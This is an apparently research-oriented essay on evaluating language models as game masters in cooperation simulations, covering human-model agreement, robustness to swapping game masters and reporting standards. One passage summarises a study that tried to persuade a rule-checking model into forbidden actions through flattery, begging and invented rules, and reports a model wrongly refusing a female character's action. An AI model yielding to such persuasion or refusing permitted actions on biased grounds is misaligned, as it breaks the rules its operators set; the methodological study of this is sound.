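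Some indirect evidence concerns how models read what people mean. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had trained people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations, written by models, of remarks in interviews with mathematics teachers. One interpretation was that a speaker who said "oh my god, that's a lot" was astonished. People gave it 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it 2 because it added something the speaker had not explicitly stated.

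A game master with the same tendency might rule that Tomas made no commitment when he says "someone has to go first, I suppose", which most people would take as a reluctant yes. The simulation would then understate cooperation. The astonished speaker was chosen because it was among the largest disagreements in a sample of 60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. The example therefore shows one way a model can differ from people, but not how often current models do.

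### Other games with people in them

Several other projects have put people and model game masters together, and none had human adjudicators rule separately on the same actions.

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RPGBENCH*, had eight models run text adventures. Fifteen people rated a subset of 20 games on factual consistency, the quality of the choices offered to the player, interest, and whether the main character's personality came through. GPT-4o scored the same qualities. The table shows how strongly the ratings of the eight models correlated, first between GPT-4o and people, then between two halves of the human ratings:

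| Quality | GPT-4o and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Choices offered | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Personality | −0.69 | −0.31 |

People agreed with each other more than GPT-4o agreed with them. But each correlation is based on only eight points, so even the correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94. People and GPT-4o also answered slightly different questions. For factual consistency, GPT-4o checked each fact about a character separately, while people gave one overall rating.

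All four qualities concern how well a model tells a story. *RPGBENCH* also checks rulings, without human judgement. Each game comes with written conditions for every event and a list of the numbers that the event changes, and a program checks whether the model applied them correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no such mistake in 76.5% of rounds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11.3%. Yet people found these two models' games equally interesting, and more interesting than those of any other model. This matters for evaluating game masters, because it shows that players can enjoy a game even when its rules are applied incorrectly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make far fewer such mistakes.

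In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) asked players directly about rulings. Their system runs a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons, with one model as narrator and another that accepts or rejects each action before it happens. Nine experienced players tried it and filled in a questionnaire. All nine had an action rejected. Asked whether the rejections were legitimate, six answered "rather yes", two "rather no" and one "no". Six thought the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around, and five felt the system mostly failed to understand what they were trying to do.

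Six out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The players were also judging rulings that went against them, so they were not neutral. The logged examples are more informative than the percentages. The model refused to let a character shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts are not physical. It also refused to let a female character explore alone because she was a girl, but accepted the same action from a male character. Readers can tell that the second ruling is wrong without a panel of Keepers, because the two actions differ only in the character's gender, which should not matter. A researcher can easily build many such pairs.

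Berlaimont and colleagues also tried to talk the checking model into forbidden actions with eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery and invented rules. They used ten prompts of each kind and ran each prompt 20 times. Of the four models tested, Llama 3.3 gave in most often and Gemma 2 9B least often. Gemma 2 9B was the Concordia Contest's official model, so the contest may have been less exposed to this problem than it would have been with a larger model. But the results may not carry over to the contest's persuasion scenes, which lacked the clear answers of the forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from two squares away.

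Wargamers have also used language models to adjudicate. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which a model acting as moderator turns the players' written plans into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen tested it on a crisis between two invented countries, giving each leader either a peaceful "dove" persona or a warlike "hawk" one. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

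This shows that the moderator's story responded to the players' intentions, which is a minimum requirement, but not that human moderators would have produced wars at the same rates. Hogan and Brennen advise against trusting the raw frequencies. The moderator's instructions also matter, because they require unexpected consequences. In one published run between two doves, the model added defections by local leaders and spreading ethnic unrest, which neither player had planned. A human moderator might or might not have done the same. Snow Globe lets a person take any role, including the moderator's, so the software for a comparison already exists.

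Other studies of model game masters look at style or enjoyment. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) finds that dialogue in generated sessions uses more adjectives and modifiers than dialogue in human ones. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) asked players to compare two model game masters but included no human game master. Epstein's replay has no human baseline either.

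### Agreement among people as the benchmark

A model's rate of agreement with human game masters means little until somebody has measured how often human game masters agree with each other on the same actions. If a model gives the same ruling as a human game master on 75% of actions, and two human game masters would agree on 95% of them, the model is a poor substitute for either person. If the two would agree on only 75%, the model agrees with a human game master as often as another human would.

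Model-human agreement and human-human agreement must also be measured in the same way to be comparable. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had 16 practising managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate ten recommended business decisions on four criteria. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the average of the 16 managers, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158 on average, ranging from −0.24 to 0.88. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the model tracks expert opinion more consistently than the experts track one another, but the first figure compares the model with an average and the second compares individual managers.

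The comparison is unfair to the managers. An average of 16 people is much steadier than any one of them, and the model alone got the benefit of being compared with it. If two people typically correlate at $r$, one person's expected correlation with the average of $k$ others is

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.158$ and $k = 15$, the formula implies that a typical manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model's 0.715 should be compared with this figure. The same formula in reverse puts the model's correlation with a single manager at about 0.33, against 0.158 between two managers. These figures are approximations, because the formula is exact only for ordinary correlations between raters whose scores vary equally. The model's correlation is still higher, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half.

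The model also rated much more harshly than the managers, which the correlation does not capture. The managers' average rating was 4.58 out of 5 and the model's was 3.53, and the model came within one point of the managers' average on only 57.5% of the ratings. Because the managers' scores were so close to the maximum, there was little variation for any two managers to agree about, which probably lowered the 0.158.

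With pass-or-fail rulings, a model can match the majority of human game masters on every action and still get the cooperation rate badly wrong. Suppose 70% of human game masters would rule that Tomas accepts a certain offer. Two of them picked at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always rules "accepts" agrees with a random human 70% of the time, and with the majority of a large panel every time. But in a simulation, the offer would always succeed instead of succeeding 70% of the time, which would raise measured cooperation. A study therefore needs to compare cooperation rates as well as agreement.

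### How to run the comparison

A sound study would start from actions that player agents took in many games, including plenty of offers, threats and promises. It would also keep the actions people disagree about, because these give a game master the most freedom. Chen and colleagues dropped such actions, for reasons that made sense in their study.

Human adjudicators should read exactly what the model game master read, including its standing instructions and its summary of earlier events. Someone who has watched the whole game knows things that the model never saw. For the same reason, Han and colleagues gave their raters the full interview transcript, which the models also had. The adjudicators and the model should also give the same kind of answer. If the simulation uses dice, both should give a chance of success before the roll.

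The adjudicators should not see the model's ruling, the original outcome, the name of the agent that wrote the action, or any proposed answer. In Epstein's replay, models that started from the rulebook's number ruled much more consistently than models that didn't, and people may well stick to a given number too.

Averaging several people's rulings on each action makes the human baseline more reliable. In the study by Han and colleagues, one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, and the average of three raters had 0.74 to 0.78. With that level of agreement, a reliability of 0.9 would take eight to ten people. If adjudicators of social actions differ as much as the 16 managers did, even 0.8 would take more than 20. A small panel may therefore be enough for climbing but far too small for persuasion. A pilot can show how much people differ before the researcher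 chooses a panel size.

Each model should rule several times, and each person should rule again on some of the actions a few weeks later, when they have mostly forgotten their first answers. People have a noise floor too, so the threshold for disagreement between a person and the model is again the mean of their two noise floors.

A comparison with human game masters could also use the four wordings of each action in CoC-Seduce, with each person ruling on only one wording of any action. This would show whether a confident tone sways people as much as it sways GPT-5.4.

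The analysis would remove each person from the panel in turn and compare both that person and the model with the remaining members, so that the model is tested in the same way as a human adjudicator. For a finding about cooperation, the researcher would also calculate the difference between agents from the human rulings alone. If the model passes agent A's proposals 20 percentage points more often than agent B's, and the people do so 18 points more often, the model's disagreements with people on single actions matter much less.

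With 200 actions, five people per action and a second ruling on a fifth of the actions, the study needs 1,200 human rulings, which would take only 40 hours at two minutes each. Agreement near 75% would then have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and somewhat more if many actions come from the same few games. The check that Epstein proposes, with two wargamers ruling on 40 actions, would have a margin of about 13 points. That makes it a good pilot, but it is too small to settle whether a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

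Like any replay, this study would not test how a game master informs the players. Testing that requires live games with a human game master. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 runs per game master, and few groups of volunteers would play that many, so live human games can probably reveal only very large differences.

### When people are the wrong standard

Human agreement suits some rulings better than others:

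| Ruling | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| Mara tries to pay 40 coins when she has 30 | Program code |
| Mara climbs the village wall in the rain | The rulebook, as several Keepers read it |
| Tomas says "someone has to go first, I suppose" | What most readers take him to mean |
| Tomas accepts or refuses Mara's offer | How often real people in his position accept |
| The joint defence stops the raiders | Evidence about comparable fights |

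When human game masters judge whether Tomas would accept an offer, they rely on their beliefs about people, and they can all share the same mistaken belief. A more direct test is to have participants play Tomas and respond to the offer themselves, with real money in place of the coins. If 60% of them accept and the language model has Tomas accept 95% of the time, the model is too generous, even if every human game master on the panel would have ruled the same way. This test applies when a study makes a claim about human cooperation. If the claim is only that one AI agent cooperates more than another under stated rules, the rulings need to follow those rules, and a human panel is useful mainly where the rules leave room for judgement.

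On the raiders, experienced adjudicators may know no more than the model. Downes-Martin's complaint about unreliable adjudication in unfamiliar situations was about human experts.

People who run games also have aims other than accuracy. An Army War College article (2025) describes a classroom wargame about an invasion of Taiwan in which instructors adjudicate with a model's help. The model compares the two sides' plans, recommends an outcome and drafts the reports. When large-scale combat breaks out, the instructors decide the result themselves and the model estimates the losses. They also change outcomes for the students' benefit, for example so that a team has to spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. That is good teaching, but a researcher who scored a model on how well it matched those instructors would penalize it for not making the same changes.

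## When dependence on the game master should invalidate a result

Suppose a study reports that agent A is more cooperative than agent B, but someone reruns it with another game master and finds B more cooperative. The researcher could withdraw the claim, restrict it to the original game master, or argue that the new game master was a bad one. Ye and colleagues point out that the field has no shared standard for how robust a simulated result must be to support a scientific claim, so the choice is up to the researcher.

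### The argument for withdrawing the claim

The case for withdrawal goes like this:

1. The claim is about the players: A is more cooperative than B.
2. Changing only the game master, to another admissible one, makes B more cooperative than A.
3. The claim doesn't mention the game master.
4. A claim that leaves out a condition implies that any reasonable choice of that condition would give the same result.
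5. So the evidence doesn't support the claim as stated.

The conclusion is only that the study hasn't shown what it claimed. A may still be more cooperative than B.

A claim's wording determines whether it is about the players. "The alliance formed in 14 of 20 runs" describes one simulation, and no later swap can make it wrong. Most headline claims are broader, such as the Concordia Contest's ranking, which is a claim about the agents in general. The wording also has to specify what counts as cooperation. In a public-goods game that Liu and colleagues simulated, giving players a willingness to spend money to make a point raised the average contribution by 1.45 credits out of 20, but lowered the share of decisions to contribute anything by 2.7 percentage points. If a new game master had the same mixed effect, a claim about "cooperation" would hold on one measure and fail on the other.

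The reversal is hard to establish because it takes an admissible game master, no other changes, players who are free to react, and enough runs to rule out luck. No cooperation study seems to have met all these conditions, so for now the argument is a warning about what a swap could show and doesn't refute any particular published result.

Papers often leave the game master out of their claims. Many name the model in their methods section, which lets others repeat the work, but a title about "LLM agents" still implies that the result holds with any game master. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about "LLM agents" in general need evidence from several frontier models.

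The most debatable step is the one about conditions that a claim leaves out. People make general claims with exceptions all the time, and "men are taller than women" survives any number of tall women. "A is more cooperative than B" could mean any of these:

- A is ahead under every admissible game master.
- A is ahead on average over the admissible game masters.
- A will probably be ahead under the next game master somebody uses.

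One genuine reversal refutes the claim that a result holds under every game master. It doesn't refute the claim that the result holds on average, and it only makes the result less likely to hold under the next game master. Someone who wants to use agent A in their own simulation cares about the next game master, and most readers probably interpret an unqualified claim that way.

### "A new game master is a new world"

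An agent responds sensibly when it stops making friendly offers that achieve nothing. If a game master treats every proposal as idle talk, A and B are playing in a harsher world, and we have no reason to expect their ranking to stay the same. Epstein also describes players whose game has diverged as "responding to a different world". On this view, a reversal shows where A's advantage holds.

The objection is right about some game masters, and in those cases the claim should describe the world it applies to, as in "A cooperates more than B where a proposal counts as a deal unless someone refuses it." A game master that requires explicit acceptance does not contradict this claim. Ye and colleagues took the same approach in part of their social-network simulation. They varied how strongly the starting network connected people with similar opinions. In the least sorted network, 46% of interactions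 were within one camp, compared with 54% in the two more sorted networks. They concluded that echo chambers formed only under some network structures, and they classed this as a limit on the claim's scope because network structure is part of the social situation.

This answer works only if the researcher can describe the difference as a feature of the simulated world, such as "where proposals bind", without naming the model, as in "when Gemini 3.1 Pro is the game master". The researcher can test the description by writing it into the other game masters' instructions. If B also comes out ahead under game master 1 when that model is told to treat proposals as nonbinding, the difference in what counts as agreement explains the reversal. If A keeps its lead, the explanation is probably wrong, and the result still depends on the model for unknown reasons.

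### "That was a bad game master"

Results from a game master that loses track of who agreed to what shouldn't count. But the researcher needs to decide in advance what disqualifies a game master, because excluding one can change the conclusion. In the invented table, A's lead over B under the five game masters was +15, +14, −4, +10 and +9 points, an average of 8.8 with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 18.2. Dropping game master 3 raises the average to 12 and changes the interval to 7.3 to 16.7, which turns a doubtful finding into a firm one. Dropping the least favorable result will always move the average the researcher's way, whether or not that game master was bad.

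Researchers sometimes find a fault only after the runs have started. Liu and colleagues wrote the checks for their simulation of families moving house before running anything, but found in the first runs that the program had failed to carry out some families' decisions to move. They added a check for this, repaired the program and repeated the affected comparisons. Their procedure doesn't allow anyone to remove or relax a check, and they did all this before testing any behavioural rule, so the repair couldn't favour one. A researcher who finds a fault in a game master after seeing the contrasts doesn't have that safeguard. The best option is then to apply the new check to every game master, including those that gave the results the researcher hoped for, and to publish the contrasts with and without the game masters that fail it.

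Measured reliability can depend heavily on which models are admitted. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 verdicts to measure how well language-model judges can tell 42 AI systems apart. With a single judge, adding test questions improves reliability only up to a ceiling. On the MT-Bench questions, that ceiling was 0.60 out of a perfect 1 when Anand counted nine judges as acceptable, and 0.80 when he counted only the six current ones. The other three included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. According to Anand, no published work states which judges would have been acceptable.

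### Why surviving every swap isn't enough

Now suppose A had led under all five game masters. If all five treat warm, vague offers as deals, and A makes such offers, then A wins every time because of this shared bias, and no swap among the five would reveal it. Models probably do share such biases, since bogus reasoning swayed the average model in the Call of Cthulhu test.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes. The judges picked the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

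$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges built from small open models, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, five game masters are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

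That number describes how much information the panel provides about its average error rate, and it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The comparison with game masters is also loose, because there are no trusted labels for rulings on persuasion. But the number is a good reason to be suspicious when five frontier models agree.

More variety helps only partly. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weak judges to six strong ones, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong judges from different companies. A weak game master would also make different mistakes, but more of them, and it might fail the competence checks. Even different types of judge can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly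 all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper type of judge.

A game master can also make the same mistakes as one of the players. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Similarly, a game master that shares Mara's false belief about when raiders attack might let a plan based on that belief succeed.

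In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents. They classed tests of internal stability as verification of the model, not as evidence that the model represents the real world. A narrator swap is a test of internal stability.

### Five ways to decide

The simplest rule is that the finding stands if A leads under every admissible game master. This suits the claim about every game master, but it works badly in small studies. With 50 episodes behind each rate in the invented table, at least one measured contrast would be negative 63% of the time even if A's true lead were 8.8 points under all five game masters. The rule also penalises thorough researchers, because each extra game master adds another chance of a negative contrast by luck. Even when A leads under all five, that is weak evidence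 for the claim about every game master. If the five were a random sample of the admissible game masters, up to 45% of the rest could still reverse the result.

Epstein's noise floor suggests a different rule, under which a reversal counts only if it is larger than a rerun of the same game master would produce. This prevents false alarms but favors small studies, because with ten episodes per cell hardly any reversal would stand out from the noise. Ye and colleagues call their own null results "not proof of robustness".

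A prediction interval answers the question about the next game master. With $G$ game masters, an average contrast $\bar D$ and a standard deviation $s$ between the contrasts, the interval for the average and the interval for one new game master are

$$\bar D \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{G}}$$

where $t$ is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, 2.78 for five game masters and a 95% interval. The interval for the average shrinks towards zero width as the researcher adds game masters. The interval for a new one doesn't, because game masters will still differ from one another.

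Epstein's load-bearing count is the easiest check to run because it needs only the logs, but it predicted the stability of his own findings too poorly to determine whether a result is invalid.

Ye and colleagues match the amount of testing to the type of claim. An *exploratory* claim, such as that a pattern might occur and deserves study, needs only modest evidence, but the researcher should still show that it doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A *mechanism* claim, about why cooperation rises or falls, needs checks on the agents, their memory, their interactions, the environment and the measurements. A *policy* claim, about what people should do in the real world, needs the most testing. Ye and colleagues also ask for more testing when a simulation is open-ended or its subject is high-stakes, such as public health.

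This ladder is sensible but gives no numbers, so two researchers could agree on the type of claim and still disagree about whether five game masters are enough. It also has no obvious place for a contest that ranks agents, since a ranking resembles an exploratory claim if nobody acts on it but works as policy advice if a company uses it to choose a negotiating agent.

### Applying the rules to the five contrasts

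The five contrasts have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 7.6. The formulas give these results:

| Rule | Result for the five contrasts | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No change of sign | B leads under game master 3 | Not "under every game master" |
| Beyond the noise floor | Spread of 7.6 points; luck alone would give about 9.6 | The reversal could be chance |
| Interval for the average | −0.6 to 18.2 | A is probably ahead on average, but this just misses the usual standard |
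| Interval for a new game master | −14 to 32 | No confident prediction |
| Load-bearing count | 22 of 500 episodes, all changing against A, would erase the lead | Fairly safe from scattered flips, but not from a one-sided bias |
| Claim ladder | Several game masters tried, nothing checked outside the models | An exploratory claim only |

Much of the width of the interval for a new game master may come from chance. The standard deviation of 7.6 reflects both chance variation between episodes and any real tendency of a game master to favour A or B. With 50 episodes per cell, chance alone would scatter the contrasts by about 9.6 points, so the five values differ by no more than they would if all five game masters treated the agents the same way. If a researcher assumed that they did, the average lead would have an interval from about 0.4 to 17.2, which just excludes zero, but the swap was meant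 to test that assumption.

The interval treats the five game masters as a random sample of the admissible ones, but a real list would contain whichever models were available and affordable. It also doesn't account for a bias that all five share, or for how the result might change with other scenarios, partners or player models.

The reversal under game master 3 is just as uncertain. Its −4 means A cooperated in 24 of 50 episodes and B in 26, so three episodes ending differently would have put A ahead. Distinguishing the −4 from the average of +12 under the other four would take about 190 episodes per cell, or 1,900 in all, and probably more, because the most extreme of five noisy results usually exaggerates the true difference. That would still cost less than most of the alternatives. The new episodes should replace the old ones in the test, because game master 3 was singled out on the basis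 of the old ones.

These calculations require more than one game master. By Anand's formula, the smallest lead that a researcher with only one could distinguish from zero, even with unlimited episodes, is 1.96 times the real standard deviation of the contrast between game masters. If the whole 7.6 points were real, this limit would be about 15 points. Someone who had used only game master 1 and found a 15-point lead would be right at the limit and couldn't know it. Anand found a similar problem in published work, where the median of 60 improvements was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, but the smallest detectable differences on his four sets of questions were 0.41 to 1.24 points.

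### What the simulation is for

Researchers can reach different verdicts from the same five contrasts because they use simulations for different purposes. Vezhnevets and colleagues' paper on Concordia's later design describes three kinds of user, adapted from a classification of tabletop role-players.

*Evaluationists* want to know which AI system does better, so they need a fair and consistent test. Vezhnevets and colleagues put the Concordia Contest in this group. For an evaluationist, the game master is a measuring instrument. A's cooperation rate can range from 48% to 80% without causing a problem, because both agents face the same game master each time. A real reversal of their order would matter a lot. The five contrasts don't yet justify ranking A above B.

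*Simulationists* want a model whose causes and effects match those of a real social process. For them, A and B might be two ways of organising a village council, and the claim might be that one produces more alliances. The game master is now part of the theory, because it determines how people like Tomas respond. The range from 48% to 80% is also a problem, since a simulationist may want to estimate how many villages would form an alliance. Counting game masters is also the wrong way to settle a disagreement. If game master 3 were the only one whose villagers accepted offers as often as real participants do, its −4 would deserve more weight than the other four results together.

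Dramatists want a good story. Vezhnevets and colleagues say that a dramatist's system may favor a satisfying narrative over consistent procedure, so its game master may break an alliance because a betrayal improves the plot. That is fine for drama, and a different story under a different game master doesn't invalidate the work. It becomes a problem if someone later calculates a cooperation rate from those runs, because the rate partly reflects the game master's bias toward certain plots.

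Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that one scenario can't serve all three purposes equally well, and that its designer has to choose a primary one. The researcher has to make that choice before listing the admissible game masters, because the list depends on it.

### Keep, narrow or withdraw

Ye and colleagues classify a claim as *robust*, *scope-limited*, *implementation-sensitive* or *inconclusive*. For a narrator swap, these verdicts imply fairly definite actions.

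A researcher can keep the claim if A leads under every admissible game master and the interval for its lead under a new game master excludes zero. The claim still covers only the game masters, scenarios and player models that the researcher tested. A claim about real people also needs evidence from real people.

Narrowing a claim is right when part of it survives a change of game master. If the rates change but their order doesn't, the researcher can drop "A cooperates 80% of the time" and keep "A cooperates more than B". If A reliably leads on average but trails under some game masters, the researcher can claim only the average lead. If the reversal depends on a feature of the simulated world, such as whether silence counts as agreement, the claim should state that feature. In Liu and colleagues' public-goods study, the strongest of five behavioural rules was the same for all four models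 tested, but the conclusions about the other four rules varied from model to model. The researchers could keep the claim about the strongest rule but had to limit the others to particular models.

Researchers should withdraw a finding when a change that shouldn't matter reverses it and there are enough runs to rule out chance. If A's lead disappears because a designer rewrote the game master's instructions as a bullet list, the claim can't be narrowed to a particular simulated world, because both versions describe the same one. Ye and colleagues reject a claim of stable cooperation in their own Prisoner's Dilemma on these grounds, because the persona's format affected the result. Researchers should also withdraw a finding that reverses when they rerun the same game master, unless more runs restore it.

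The result of the five contrasts is inconclusive. The researcher has no good reason to withdraw the claim, because chance is enough to explain the reversal, but should qualify it, because chance is almost enough to explain the lead too.

Researchers can also redesign a simulation so that less of the result depends on the game master. Epstein recommends using a program for everything a program can check, then stating how much of the score the model still decides. If the score is a sum of its parts and the model decides 15% of it, changing the game master can't move the total by more than 15%. That could still be enough to reorder close competitors or move a result across a pass mark.

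How a model scores also matters. When Anand's judges compared two answers side by side instead of giving each a mark, their individual preferences for particular systems almost disappeared, and the reliability ceiling rose to 0.986. However, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so a scoring model that compares two agents' runs would need to judge each pair in both orders.

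### What to report

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge publish a short *adjudication statement*. It has eight items, which carry over to a cooperation study with small changes:

| Item | What a cooperation study would report |
|---|---|
| Method | How much freedom the game master has, whether it can leave a proposal open, and how the study counts open proposals |
| The game master | Model and version, provider, temperature, length limit, reasoning setting, any agent session around it, and what happens after a refusal or unreadable reply |
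| Instructions | The full text, and the order in which the game master receives actions |
| Agreement | How many rulings change when another developer's model rules on the same actions |
| Share of the result | Which outcomes the program decides and which the game master decides |
| Human audit | How many rulings people checked, who they were, and how often they disagreed |
| Load-bearing count | How many rulings each main finding rests on |
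| Noise floor | How many outcomes change when the same game master rules again |

Epstein's own statement is missing some of the models' settings because he hadn't saved them. Settings are easy to record during a simulation but often impossible to recover afterwards.

The statement was designed for systems that grade finished work, so it doesn't cover everything a live simulation needs. A cooperation study should also describe how the game master decides what each player learns, name the player model separately, and use full re-runs to report the contrast under every admissible game master. It should list the excluded game masters and explain why each was excluded.

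Ye and colleagues' *Social Simulation Audit Card* covers the claim itself. It has five steps, which would look like this for the invented study:

1. **State the claim.** A cooperates more than B in this scenario. This is a comparison of agents, and the sign of the contrast is what has to survive.
2. **Sort the changes.** The game master's model and the wording of its instructions shouldn't matter. The standard for what counts as an agreement is part of the situation, so a change there would limit the claim's scope.
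3. **Register the test.** Before any results come in, the researcher files the five game masters, the competence checks, the number of episodes, and the condition for keeping the claim. One such condition is that the interval for a new game master lies above zero.
4. **Report the sensitivity.** The paper gives all five contrasts with their uncertainty, since a significance test alone doesn't show whether the claim survived.
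5. **Set the scope.** The researcher picks one of the four verdicts and limits it to the conditions tested.

A researcher who uses the card has to add the game master to Ye and colleagues' list of things to vary. For the invented study, the published claim could then read: "Across five game masters, A cooperated more than B by 8.8 points on average (95% interval −0.6 to 18.2). B cooperated more under one of the five, and 50 episodes per cell were too few to tell whether that was chance."
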